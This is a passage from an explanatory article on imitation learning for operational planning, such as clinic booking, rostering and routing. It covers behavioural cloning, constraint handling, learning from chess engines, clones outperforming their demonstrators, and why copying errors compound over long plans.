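# Imitation learning for operational planning: how the approaches compare and why they fail under distribution shift

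## What does it mean to learn planning from demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from records of decisions that someone or something has already made. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as learning a policy by observing one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. It is also called "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning". Much of the research comes from robotics and self-driving cars, but the idea also applies to operational planning, such as rostering staff, routing vans, ordering stock or running a power grid. These jobs involve long sequences of decisions, where early choices limit later ones.

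### A receptionist's problem

The test problem in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) is a receptionist's job of booking patients into a clinic session by phone. Four physicians each have 300 minutes and 20 appointment slots. Around a hundred patients call one at a time, roughly 25 of them urgent and 75 routine, and the urgent ones tend to call late. The receptionist either refuses each caller or books them with an eligible physician. The penalty is 200 points for refusing an urgent patient and 50 for refusing a routine one. Booking a patient with an eligible physician they did not ask for carries a tenth of the refusal penalty, which is 20 points for an urgent patient and 5 for a routine one.

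The *state* $s$ is whatever the receptionist needs to know at the moment of the call: the caller's priority and expected appointment length, which physicians can see them and which one they prefer, and how full each physician's diary already is. The *decision* $a$ (most papers say "action") is a refusal or the name of a physician. The *transition* is the step to the next state: a booking takes a slot and some minutes out of one diary, and then chance supplies another caller. The *cost* $C(s,a)$ is the penalty for making decision $a$ in state $s$. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of decisions in the plan, here the number of calls. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps the current state to a decision, or to probabilities over decisions, and $\pi^*$ denotes the expert's policy. The *total expected cost* of a policy is

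$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the expectation averages over who happens to ring and, if the policy itself involves chance, over its decisions. These symbols mostly follow Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced the standard interactive method. Ross and colleagues assume that every single cost lies between 0 and 1, and dividing the clinic's penalties by 200 satisfies that.

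Now suppose that one opening is left and a routine patient is on the line. Refusing costs 50 for certain. Accepting costs nothing at once, but if an urgent patient calls later and needs that opening, the clinic pays 200. If $p$ is the probability of that later call, then, ignoring everything else, the receptionist should refuse whenever $200p$ exceeds 50, that is, whenever $p$ is above one quarter. The job requires planning because the right decision depends on calls that have not come yet.

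Planning also differs from ordinary prediction because a planner's outputs affect its own later inputs. A program that reads postcodes, by contrast, can misread one envelope without affecting the next. Standard statistical learning assumes that examples are independent and that those in use come from the same source as those in training. As Ross and colleagues point out, a learner that acts breaks this assumption. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this effect of outputs on later inputs feedback and describe two ways it occurs. A decision can change the world, as when a booking fills a slot, or designers can give the program its own previous decision as an input. The difficulty disappears when the horizon is a single decision ($T=1$). A firm that solves a new delivery-routing problem every morning, with nothing carried over from the day before,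 may face a very hard optimisation problem, but learning to copy its solutions is plain supervised learning, the fitting of a model to examples with known answers.

### Why copy, and whom

Some organisations use imitation learning because nobody can write the objective down. Gawas and colleagues chose the 200 and the 50 themselves, but a real clinic would struggle to say how many routine refusals equal one urgent refusal. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an optimiser can exploit a badly written objective in ways its designers never wanted. For instance, if the objective has no penalty for ignoring patients' preferences, an optimiser will assign patients to physicians they did not ask for whenever that avoids a refusal. Records of a good receptionist's decisions reflect these trade-offs without anyone having to state them.

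Other organisations have a good objective but cannot optimise it fast enough. A solver (an optimisation program) that considers many ways the afternoon could go before each booking may take seconds or minutes while a patient waits on the phone. The solver can instead run in advance on simulated sessions, and a model trained on its answers can then reply in milliseconds. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also mention that such a model needs only a small, fixed amount of memory and, conveniently, no human at decision time.

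These motives differ greatly in what they let an analyst check afterwards. If the expert is a slow solver, the cost function exists, so the analyst can simulate the learned policy and measure $J(\pi)$ directly. When the expert is a person with an unstated objective, the analyst can measure little beyond agreement with that person or some proxy for quality. Under either motive, imitation does not in general aim to outperform the expert, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say. Gammelli and colleagues caution that imitation may be the wrong tool where trial runs take few resources. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against a stated reward, may work better there.

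In imitation learning, the *expert* is the person, rule or solver whose decisions the learner imitates, however good or bad those decisions are. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the expert's decisions in them, such as the log of one booking session. Human experts use context that no model of the clinic includes, but they are inconsistent, they make mistakes, and their time is expensive. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even a perfect copy of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly, because it reproduces what the expert did, not what they meant to do.

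Rules and solvers are more consistent and can produce demonstrations in bulk. They differ mainly in how they account for the future. Gawas and colleagues sort them into five kinds, described here using the clinic example.

| Expert | Treatment of the calls still to come | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic rule | Ignores them | Books the preferred physician if there is room, otherwise any eligible one |
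| Deterministic solver | Replaces them with a single forecast | Plans as though the forecast were certain |
| Hindsight expert | Uses the actual list of later callers | Reserves the room that the urgent callers will in fact need |
| Two-stage stochastic solver | Samples many possible lists | Picks the booking with the lowest average cost, assuming that the rest of the list becomes known straight afterwards |
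| Multi-stage stochastic solver | Lets them arrive one by one, as in life | Plans for a fresh decision at every call; usually far too expensive to compute |

The hindsight expert achieves the lowest cost any policy could on a given day, but it is the only expert in the table whose decisions rely on facts that nobody at the telephone could have. Whether this makes it a good or a poor source of demonstrations has to be tested empirically. Solvers of any kind may also stop early, at a time limit or once they can prove that their answer is within, say, 2% of the best possible one, so their demonstrations are often near-optimal rather than optimal.

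### Where a policy leads, and how to test it

Two receptionists with different booking habits will have different diaries by mid-afternoon. The *state distribution* describes which states a policy tends to reach. Let $d_\pi^t$ be the probability of each state at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has made all the earlier decisions, and let $d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$ be the average over the $T$ steps of the plan. This distribution puts a lot of weight on full diaries if the policy accepts everyone, and more weight on diaries with gaps if it reserves slots for urgent patients.

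*Occupancy* counts decisions as well as states: $\rho_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often state $s$ and decision $a$ occur together when $\pi$ is in control. (Many papers use a discounted version, which gives later steps less weight.) The total cost then takes a very short form,

$$J(\pi) = T\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\left[C(s,a)\right].$$

Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same total expected cost under any cost function. So a policy that matches the expert's occupancy also matches the expert's total expected cost, even when the expert's objective is unknown.

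The same distinction applies to testing. An *open-loop test* replays a recorded session. At each call, the policy receives the state the expert faced, and the tester checks whether its decision matches the expert's. The replay then moves to the next recorded state, whatever the policy chose. A *closed-loop test* runs the policy in a simulator or a live clinic, so that its own bookings fill the diary it has to work with, and scores the outcome. Open-loop tests are easy to run and need only the log, but they measure agreement on states from $d_{\pi^*}$, whereas a policy in use encounters states from $d_\pi$. Spencer and colleagues report that practitioners have often seen the two kinds of score diverge dramatically. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make the corresponding point about robots: completing a task depends on the physical effects of actions, which a plausible-looking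 sequence of actions does not establish.

Counting agreements also ignores how serious each disagreement is. Sending a routine patient to their second-choice physician carries a penalty of 5 and turning away an urgent one carries a penalty of 200, but a simple error count treats each as one mistake. Some disagreements do no harm, since two bookings can be equally good. An open-loop score can therefore make a policy look better or worse than it is.

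The main families of methods differ in how they deal with the gap between $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$.

- *Behavioural cloning* (BC) ignores it. It treats each recorded state as a separate question with the expert's decision as the answer, and fits a policy by supervised learning. In symbols it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$, where $\ell$ measures disagreement with the expert in state $s$.
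- *Interactive imitation* goes after the quantity that matters in use, $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. Nobody can write $d_\pi$ down in advance, but running the policy produces samples from it. The standard method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the learner, has the expert label the states it reached, adds them to the data and retrains, over and over. The expert has to be available throughout.
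- *Occupancy matching* trains the learner until its pairs of state and decision occur about as often as the expert's. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the adversarial version, which trains a second model to tell expert behaviour from learner behaviour and uses that model's output as the training signal.
- *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward, or objective, that would explain the expert's decisions, and then plans with it. The hope is that an objective will outlast the circumstances in which someone recorded the decisions. The catch is that several objectives can explain the same decisions equally well.

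### Four sources of failure

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in the training data and the situations in use. Much of the imitation learning literature uses the term "covariate shift", usually for the case where the learner's own errors cause the difference. Both terms are too broad to diagnose a failure, because a system trained to imitate a receptionist can fail for at least four reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another.

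**Learner-induced shift** is the change in the state distribution caused by the learner's own departures from the expert. Suppose the clone accepts three routine patients in the morning whom the receptionist would have refused. By early afternoon the diary is fuller than any diary in the log at that hour. The clone has no example of how to handle it, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the logged cases. This can happen even if the clinic has not changed and the clone has all the information the receptionist had. How fast the errors grow with $T$ depends mainly on whether a planner can recover from a mistake. The telltale sign is a policy that scores well in open-loop tests but gets steadily worse during a closed-loop run. The direct remedy is to collect expert decisions for the overfull diaries.

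**Missing information** means that the expert's decisions depended on something the learner cannot observe. The receptionist hears that a caller is breathless and finds a slot, but the log records only "routine, ten minutes". A hindsight expert is an extreme case, since its bookings depend on the whole list of later callers. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, note that standard methods assume the learner observes every variable the expert does. In practice, experts often have extra sensors or context. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the log omits the reason that two seemingly identical calls received different decisions. Missing information can cause *misspecification*, where no policy the learner can represent equals the expert's, as can a model that is too simple for the job.

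**Misleading cues** are inputs that correlate with the expert's decisions in the records but are not the reason for them. For example, a booking screen might show whether the previous caller got an appointment. Refusals come in runs because a full diary stays full, so the rule "refuse if the last caller was refused" matches the log most of the time. A clone that has learned this rule and is put in control makes one unnecessary refusal and then keeps refusing, even though slots are free. An open-loop test on more sessions from the same log will not reveal the fault, because the cue also predicts the expert's decisions there.

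Spencer and colleagues would object to treating this case separately. They argue that when a self-driving car keeps braking because it braked a moment ago, the failure is a more visible form of learner-induced shift, since the car's own mistake corrupts its next input. Their argument is good for that example, but a cue can also stop predicting the right decision for reasons unrelated to the learner's actions. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes clones that predict the expert very well in the training setting but are brittle elsewhere, because they rely on correlations that need not hold when the measurements or hidden conditions behave differently. Removing an input may fix this kind of failure, which suggests that the problem is not just a shortage of examples.

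**Changed conditions** are differences between training and use in the problem itself: its dynamics, demand, network, objective or size. At the clinic, a physician might leave, or a nearby practice might close, so that urgent patients start ringing at nine in the morning. Management might decide that seeing one's own doctor matters more than it used to. The clinic might merge with two others and have twelve diaries instead of four. Even a perfect copy of the old receptionist's policy can fail here, whereas in the other three cases the failure comes from copying the policy imperfectly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) similarly separates the classical worry about compounding errors from a setting in which the learner trains on recorded demonstrations and the dynamics may then shift arbitrarily.

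Real failures combine these causes. The clone that relies on the previous refusal may run for months without visible harm until the urgent calls move to the morning. Then the misleading cue, the new demand and the clone's own bad bookings all distort the diary in the same direction. An analyst who sees only the final cost will find it hard to tell which to fix first.

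## How well does copying an expert's decisions work?

Behavioural cloning needs less than any other family of methods, only a log of the expert's decisions and a standard supervised learning program. It doesn't require a simulator, a stated objective or further access to the expert. It can work surprisingly well, but its performance depends on easily overlooked choices, such as the loss function, how constraints are handled and what exactly the learner copies from the expert.

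### From a log to a policy

Suppose the clinic has logged 500 booking sessions of 100 calls each. The analyst splits them into 50,000 separate examples $(s, a^*)$, where $a^*$ is the receptionist's decision in state $s$. The analyst also sets aside a few sessions for tuning the model and a few for a final test. Holding out whole sessions is better than holding out individual calls, because neighbouring calls share almost the same diary and a held-out call could nearly duplicate a training example.

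Next comes a model $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which could be anything from a small decision tree to a large neural network. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from the expert on one example. For choices from a list, such as which physician to book, the usual loss is the *log loss*,

$$\ell(s,a^*) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s).$$

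The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the receptionist's actual choice a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if it gave that choice 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For quantities, such as how many crates to order, the usual loss is the squared error $(\pi_\theta(s)-a^*)^2$. Training stops when the loss on the tuning sessions no longer falls, since further training would mostly make the model memorise the log. After training, the program feeds the current state to the model and carries out the most probable decision.

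Training with squared error can make a model average an expert's decisions, even when the average is a bad decision. Suppose a shop pays a flat fee per delivery, so its manager orders either a full load of 100 crates or nothing. On days with middling stock, she does each about half the time, and both are sensible. The model's best prediction $m$ minimises $\tfrac12 m^2 + \tfrac12(100-m)^2$, which gives $m=50$. If the shop followed it, it would pay the full delivery fee for half a load, which the manager never did. Log loss over a list of possible order sizes avoids this, because the model can give 0 and 100 a probability of one half each, and the program then picks one.

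The problem can return when a plan has several parts. Say a rota always puts one nurse on the early shift and one on the late shift, and Ana and Ben swap at random. A model that predicts each nurse's shift separately learns that each has a 50% chance of working early, and can easily put them both on the early shift. To avoid this, the model has to predict Ben's shift based on the one already chosen for Ana.

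### Decisions have to satisfy constraints

A rota with no nurse on the late shift is a poor imitation of the expert's, and the ward also cannot run it. Plans have hard constraints, but the log loss does not include them, so the clone learns them only to the extent that they show up in the examples.

Copying an expert's decisions may teach a model a great deal, but even rare errors add up over a long plan. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on moves chosen by the chess engine Stockfish 16, then checked how often its preferred move was legal when nothing forced it to be. The rate was 100% on standard openings, 99.6% on puzzles and 99.5% on positions from ordinary games. If a model trained to copy a booking agent broke a rule on 0.5% of calls, independently each time, about 40% of its 100-call sessions would contain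 at least one impossible booking.

A chess program can avoid illegal moves by listing the legal ones and choosing only among them, as Ruoss and colleagues did in actual play. The same filter works for the receptionist, who has five options per call. It is much harder to apply when a single decision is an entire delivery route or a month's rota, because nobody can list all the permitted ones. Checking one step at a time doesn't fully solve this, because a van can make only permitted stops and still be unable to reach the last customer on time.

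Gawas and colleagues distinguish two ways to set up cloning for such problems. One is to predict the decision itself and repair it afterwards. In one scheduling system they describe, a model trained on a solver's answers predicts each job's machine and then its start time, and a final step removes any clashes in the schedule. A repair can move to the closest permitted plan or apply a rule of thumb, and either can make the plan somewhat more expensive.

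The other is to predict the parameters of an optimisation problem and leave the decision to a solver. At the clinic, the model could predict how much each remaining slot is worth if held back for an urgent caller, and a solver could then choose the booking. Training compares outcomes instead of decisions. The loss is the *regret*,

$$C(s,\pi_\theta(s),\omega) - C(s,a^*,\omega),$$

where $\omega$ stands for what turned out to happen, such as who rang later, and $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the decision the solver reaches with the predicted parameters. Unlike a count of mismatches, regret ignores harmless disagreements. Gawas and colleagues describe it as never negative. That holds if the expert's decision was the best possible one for $\omega$, as a hindsight expert's is, but a learner can beat a weaker expert on a given day.

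If the predicted numbers appear only in the objective, any plan the solver returns satisfies the constraints, so the clinic can carry it out even if bad predictions make it a poor plan. If they appear in the constraints, the plan may be infeasible. For example, if a model predicts ten minutes for a twenty-minute appointment, the solver can schedule more work than fits in a physician's 300 minutes. The designers then have to add a penalty for infeasible outcomes to the loss, and sometimes a correction step, so this version has the same repair problem as direct prediction.

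Parameter prediction also needs a solver call for every decision, though usually on an easier problem than the original, and it is hard to train. Raising the predicted value of a slot slightly will usually leave the solver's booking unchanged, so the regret stays the same and the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the prediction. At some threshold, the booking changes and the regret jumps. Researchers address this by adding random noise to the parameters, which smooths the jumps, or by minimising a substitute for regret that changes more gradually. They have used the best-known substitute, SPO+, in last-mile delivery, energy systems and ship management.

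As of 2026, there is only a limited understanding of which approach is stronger in general, according to Gawas and colleagues. Parameter prediction looks safer when the hard constraints are known exactly and there is time to run a solver, because the solver guarantees that the plan meets those constraints, whereas a direct clone only tends to meet them.

### Learning from the tasks an expert passed over

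A recorded decision also shows which options the expert rejected. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) based a cloning method on this information in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*. When an expert starts one task out of twenty, the log shows that the expert preferred it to each of the other nineteen, though not how those nineteen rank among themselves.

Let $x_i$ be a list of numbers describing task $i$ (its deadline, its distance, whether its equipment is free) and let $z$ describe the overall situation, such as how fast the workers travel. If the expert chose task $i$ and passed over task $j$, the method creates two training examples,

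$$[\,z,\; x_i - x_j\,] \to 1, \qquad [\,z,\; x_j - x_i\,] \to 0,$$

and does so for every task passed over. A classifier $f(i,j)$ learns from these examples to predict whether the expert would prefer $i$ to $j$. To schedule, the program picks the task with the highest total $\sum_j f(i,j)$. A second classifier decides whether to start that task now or leave the worker idle. The description $z$ has to stay outside the subtraction, because it is the same for both tasks and would cancel to zero.

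Comparing tasks in pairs turns each decision into dozens of examples, half of them positive, so the method can learn from very few schedules. Because the model compares only two tasks at a time, it can be trained on schedules with twenty tasks and run on schedules with forty. However, the comparisons may be inconsistent. For example, the classifier may rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on artificial problems with two workers and 20 tasks. The expert was a program that switched between three rules depending on whether travel, shared equipment or deadlines were the bottleneck. A decision tree trained on pairs of tasks chose the right task at the right time in 95% of cases and correctly stayed idle in 96%, better than models that scored each task separately or considered all tasks at once. After tuning, it reached at least 90% on both measures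 with five perfect schedules, or with 15 schedules from an expert that picked a random wrong task 20% of the time. These scores are open-loop, and a rule-based expert is among the easiest kinds to copy.

The missile-defence test was closer to real planning, because the learned policy had to play whole games. Players of a naval training game deploy decoys to lure incoming missiles away from a ship, and a decoy that works now can steer a later missile into the ship. The data included 16 scenarios in which at least one player had stopped every missile. The researchers trained the policy on successful games from 15 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each scenario had been used as the test. The learned policy averaged 87,540 points, compared with 74,728 for the human players, and beat the average player in 12 of the 16 scenarios.

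That result is weaker than it looks. The policy learned only from successful defences, whereas the human average includes the failures, so part of the gain comes from choosing good demonstrations. The paper also understates the p-value. It reports $p < 0.011$, but the probability of 12 or more heads in 16 fair coin tosses is about 0.038, and 0.011 is roughly the figure for 13 or more. The corrected value is still below the usual 5% threshold, but not by much.

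For the hospital test, seven nurses who manage beds and staff on a Boston labour ward spent two and a half hours on a realistic simulation, which produced just over 3,000 decisions. The policy learned from these decisions then advised 15 other nurses on where to put each new patient and who should care for her. In some runs it deliberately gave its lowest-ranked advice instead of its highest-ranked. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations (88%) and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones (88%), so the policy had clearly learned to give advice that nurses consider sensible. However, acceptance is weaker evidence than patient outcomes, and a nurse who overrules bad advice also stops it from affecting the next decision. Some of the advice was rejected because the policy lacked information. For example, one room had cardiac monitors, but nobody had told the researchers to record that.

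### Using a clone to speed up an exact search

Gombolay and colleagues also used the learned policy to give a solver a starting schedule, a use that does not depend on the policy being right. Solvers for hard scheduling problems often use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into smaller and smaller cases and discards any case that cannot beat the best complete schedule found so far. Starting with a good schedule lets the solver discard far more cases early on.

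In the researchers' system, the learned policy built a first schedule for the missile-defence problem. If a decision would break the rules outright, such as deploying a decoy that would draw a missile onto the ship, a quick check blocked it and the program tried the policy's next choice. The commercial solver Gurobi then searched from the finished schedule until it found one that was optimal to within a tolerance of 0.001.

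Combining the policy with Gurobi was 4.6 times faster than Gurobi alone with 10 missiles, 7.9 times faster with 15 and 9.5 times faster with 20, although the policy had trained only on 10-missile games. Because the solver still proves the final answer, a bad imitation slows the solution but doesn't make the plan worse.

To test how good the imitation has to be, the researchers planted one to three errors in schedules for the artificial problems. The total cost of the starting schedule affected the search time much more than the number of errors did. The speed advantage disappeared once that cost reached a limit of 1.12 to 1.88 times the optimum, depending on the type of problem and error. The limits were lowest, at 1.12 to 1.14, for problems dominated by deadlines.

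These 2018 results used small models and an older solver, so the exact ratios are of historical interest. But the idea has lasted, and the 2026 survey by Gawas and colleagues lists many systems that imitate slow but effective choices inside a solver, such as which case to split next or which part of the search to skip.

### Copying the move or copying the judgement

An expert that is a program can supply a value for every option as well as its decision. Ruoss and colleagues used this to compare cloning with imitation based on those values. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and had the chess program Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single processor about 8,900 days.

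They then trained *transformers*, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on three targets. The first version predicted the value of each move and played the highest-valued move. The second predicted the value of a position and played the move that left the opponent worst off. The third was a plain clone, trained with the log loss to predict Stockfish's preferred move. None searched ahead during play. The comparison below uses small versions with 9 million parameters. Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means scoring about three points out of four.

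| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Elo lead over the clone, same games | Elo lead over the clone, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Predicting move values works better partly because it provides more training data. Each position has around 30 legal moves and so yields around 30 examples. When every version was trained on 40 million examples, the two value predictors played equally well, but the clone stayed about 250 points behind both. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the clone trails because its data record only which move was best, not how good the others were. They expect that training on Stockfish's full ranking would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

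Agreement with the expert is a poor guide to quality, as the middle column shows. The clone chose Stockfish's move almost as often as the position-value version did (56.7% against 58.5%), but it solved far fewer puzzles and lost heavily in play, evidently because its mistakes were worse. Training a clone only on best moves gives it no information about which alternatives are nearly as good and which lose the queen.

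The largest model had 270 million parameters and predicted move values. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, and took 57 milliseconds per move compared with about 1.5 seconds for its expert. It did not match the expert's strength. In a tournament between programs it rated 2299, while Stockfish, with a similar 50 milliseconds per move, rated 2711. The model also sometimes drew games it was winning easily. In those positions several moves would share the top value, and since the network had no memory of its earlier moves, it could choose moves that were each fine but belonged to different plans for finishing the game. The researchers patched this by letting Stockfish choose in such positions.

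For operational planning, the lesson applies mainly where the expert is a solver, because a solver can score the options it rejects. Those scores seem worth recording. A receptionist's log doesn't contain them. The pairwise method of Gombolay and colleagues does use the rejected options, but only the fact that they were rejected, not how much worse they were.

### When a clone beats its demonstrators

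A clone can sometimes outperform the experts it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen for a clone that learns from several people at once. With enough data, the log loss drives the model towards the average of their behaviour: if the experts' probabilities for decision $a$ in state $s$ are $f_1(a\mid s),\dots,f_k(a\mid s)$, the model learns

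$$\bar f(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a\mid s).$$

A clone that draws its decisions at random from $\bar f$ scores the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. The result changes if the clone favours the more probable decisions. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls this by replacing each probability $q$ with $q^{1/\tau}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the clone approaches always making the most common decision, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

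Suppose three receptionists each handle 70% of calls correctly and make random mistakes on the rest. The correct decision is then the most common one in the log for every situation, so a clone that copies the most common decision is always right. But copying the majority also amplifies mistakes that people share. If two of the three wrongly believe that Dr Patel does not see children, most of the logged decisions will be refusals, and the clone will always refuse those patients, even though the third receptionist never did.

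Zhang and colleagues trained three chess networks on games by weak players, with ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two networks played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably ones where individual players tend to blunder. The third network did not outperform the players it was trained on. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random mistakes. They found less variety in the stronger groups' moves, which supports this explanation, but with only three networks it remains a plausible guess.

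*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up from 2025, calls this effect skill denoising and confirms that it requires uncorrelated errors.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a clone can outperform the experts it copies. In skill selection, the experts have different specialities, and the clone learns from each expert's strengths. A model trained on the logs of a day manager and a night manager could run both shifts better than either manager could, as long as each mostly worked their own shift. In skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge that no single expert had, which requires varied data with examples of such combinations. The evidence for all three comes from controlled experiments, not from working organisations.

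These conditions fit the other results fairly well. Stockfish is a single, consistent expert that makes few random mistakes for a majority vote to remove, and the models trained to imitate it remained weaker than it. The missile-defence policy beat the average player, but the researchers had already removed failed games from its training data. This filtering is simple and effective whenever the log records outcomes.

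It is less clear how much an operational planner can gain from voting. A vote needs several decisions about the same situation, and two diaries are rarely identical. Chess has the same problem. Most positions after the opening occur only once, so the network has to pool decisions across positions it represents as similar. The theory of Zhang and colleagues also assumes that the situations a clone meets in use match those in training, which stops being true once the clone's own bookings start to change the diaries. Gawas and colleagues note that most research on combining imperfect experts comes from robotics, and that the approach remains largely unexplored in combinatorial planning.

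## Why do small copying errors grow over a long plan?

A clone's mistakes can lead it into states that the log doesn't cover, where it is likely to make more. Researchers have known since 2010 how much this can hurt performance over a long plan. More recent work has found conditions under which the effect stays modest, and others under which it is far worse than the 2010 result suggests.

### The quadratic bound

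Let the clone's error rate, $e$, be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at a step, averaged over the plan and measured on states the expert reached. As before, each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the bound on the clone's extra cost grows with the square of the plan's length.

To see why, imagine the clone and the receptionist handling the same list of callers side by side. Until their first disagreement, their diaries are identical, so the clone is still in a state the expert reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$, the error rate at that step. After that, the error rate on the expert's states no longer limits what the clone does. In the worst case it pays 1 more than the receptionist on that step and on every later one, which makes $T-t+1$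 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) says that arguments of this kind "reduce" imitation to supervised learning. They turn any guarantee about the error rate into a guarantee about cost, but with a factor of $T^2$ rather than the $T$ one might have hoped for.

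A simple case shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the clone errs with probability 0.01 at each step, and a mistake is permanent. A van boards the wrong ferry, say, and misses every remaining delivery. The step with the mistake costs 1, and so does each step after it. The probability that the van has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-e)^t$, so the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right].$$

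By contrast, a van that loses one delivery after each wrong turn and is back on its route for the next loses only $Te$ deliveries on average.

| Steps in the plan | Expected cost if a mistake is permanent | Expected cost if every mistake is undone at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Lengthening a plan from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the total cost of permanent mistakes by about 70. Lengthening it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the cost by only 24, because nearly every run of 1,000 steps fails early and the cost can't exceed 1 per step. The growth is close to quadratic only while most runs are still free of mistakes.

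### Recoverability

The two vans have the same error rate, but their mistakes have very different consequences. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, express the difference as a *recoverability parameter* $\mu$. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ onwards if someone makes decision $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then takes over for the rest of the plan. In terms of costs, the parameter is

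$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\;\left[\,Q_t(s,a)-Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\,\right],$$

the most that a single wrong decision can add to the bill when an expert handles everything afterwards. It equals $T$ for the van on the ferry and 1 for the van that takes a wrong turn. A problem is recoverable if $\mu$ stays small as plans get longer.

A mistake can be recoverable even if it can't be undone. If the clone books a routine patient whom the receptionist would have refused, nobody may be able to cancel the booking, but it fills only one opening. A receptionist who took over at that point might have to turn away one urgent patient later, or two if the appointment was long, whether the session had 100 calls or 1,000.

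There is a catch in the definition, which is that the *expert* does the recovering. A driver who missed a turning would go back. A clone trained on that driver's logs may never have seen the van off its route, and could just keep going. Its costs would then follow the middle column of the table even though the problem is recoverable. A standard identity from reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, makes this precise:

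$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \mu\, T\, e_\pi,$$

where $e_\pi$ is the error rate on the states that the *clone* reaches. When $\mu$ is small, the cost grows only in proportion to $T$, provided that $e_\pi$ is small too. Cloning controls $e$, and $e_\pi$ can be far larger. DAgger targets $e_\pi$ directly, and Ross and colleagues proved that, under additional assumptions, this yields a policy that performs well on the states it reaches.

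### When the length of the plan stops mattering

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was usually read as showing that cloning is a poor choice for long plans. Foster and colleagues asked how much of the problem comes from cloning itself and how much from the analysis. They accept that the bound is tight, since a problem with only three states reaches it. However, the bound assumes a given error rate, whereas an organisation starts with a number of recorded sessions, and the error rate that results from them can depend on how long they are.

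Their argument replaces the error rate per step with the probability that a whole run contains any disagreement at all. If a run contains none, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done and the extra cost is zero. If it contains at least one, the extra cost is at most $R$, the largest total that a run can cost. So

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; R\times\Pr(\text{the run contains a disagreement}).$$

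The clone and the expert go through identical states until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever is in control. The analysis therefore doesn't need to account for the unfamiliar states the clone reaches afterward. In the ferry example, an error rate of 1% per step over 100 steps makes this probability 63%. If the probability were 1% per run, the expected extra cost would be at most 1, no matter what happened after the disagreement.

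The log loss is what keeps this probability under control. Adding up the log loss over all the steps of a session gives the log loss for the session as a whole, so a clone that minimises it is fitting entire sessions. Suppose that the model can represent $|\Pi|$ different policies and that the log contains $n$ independent sessions. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

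$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; 8R\;\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

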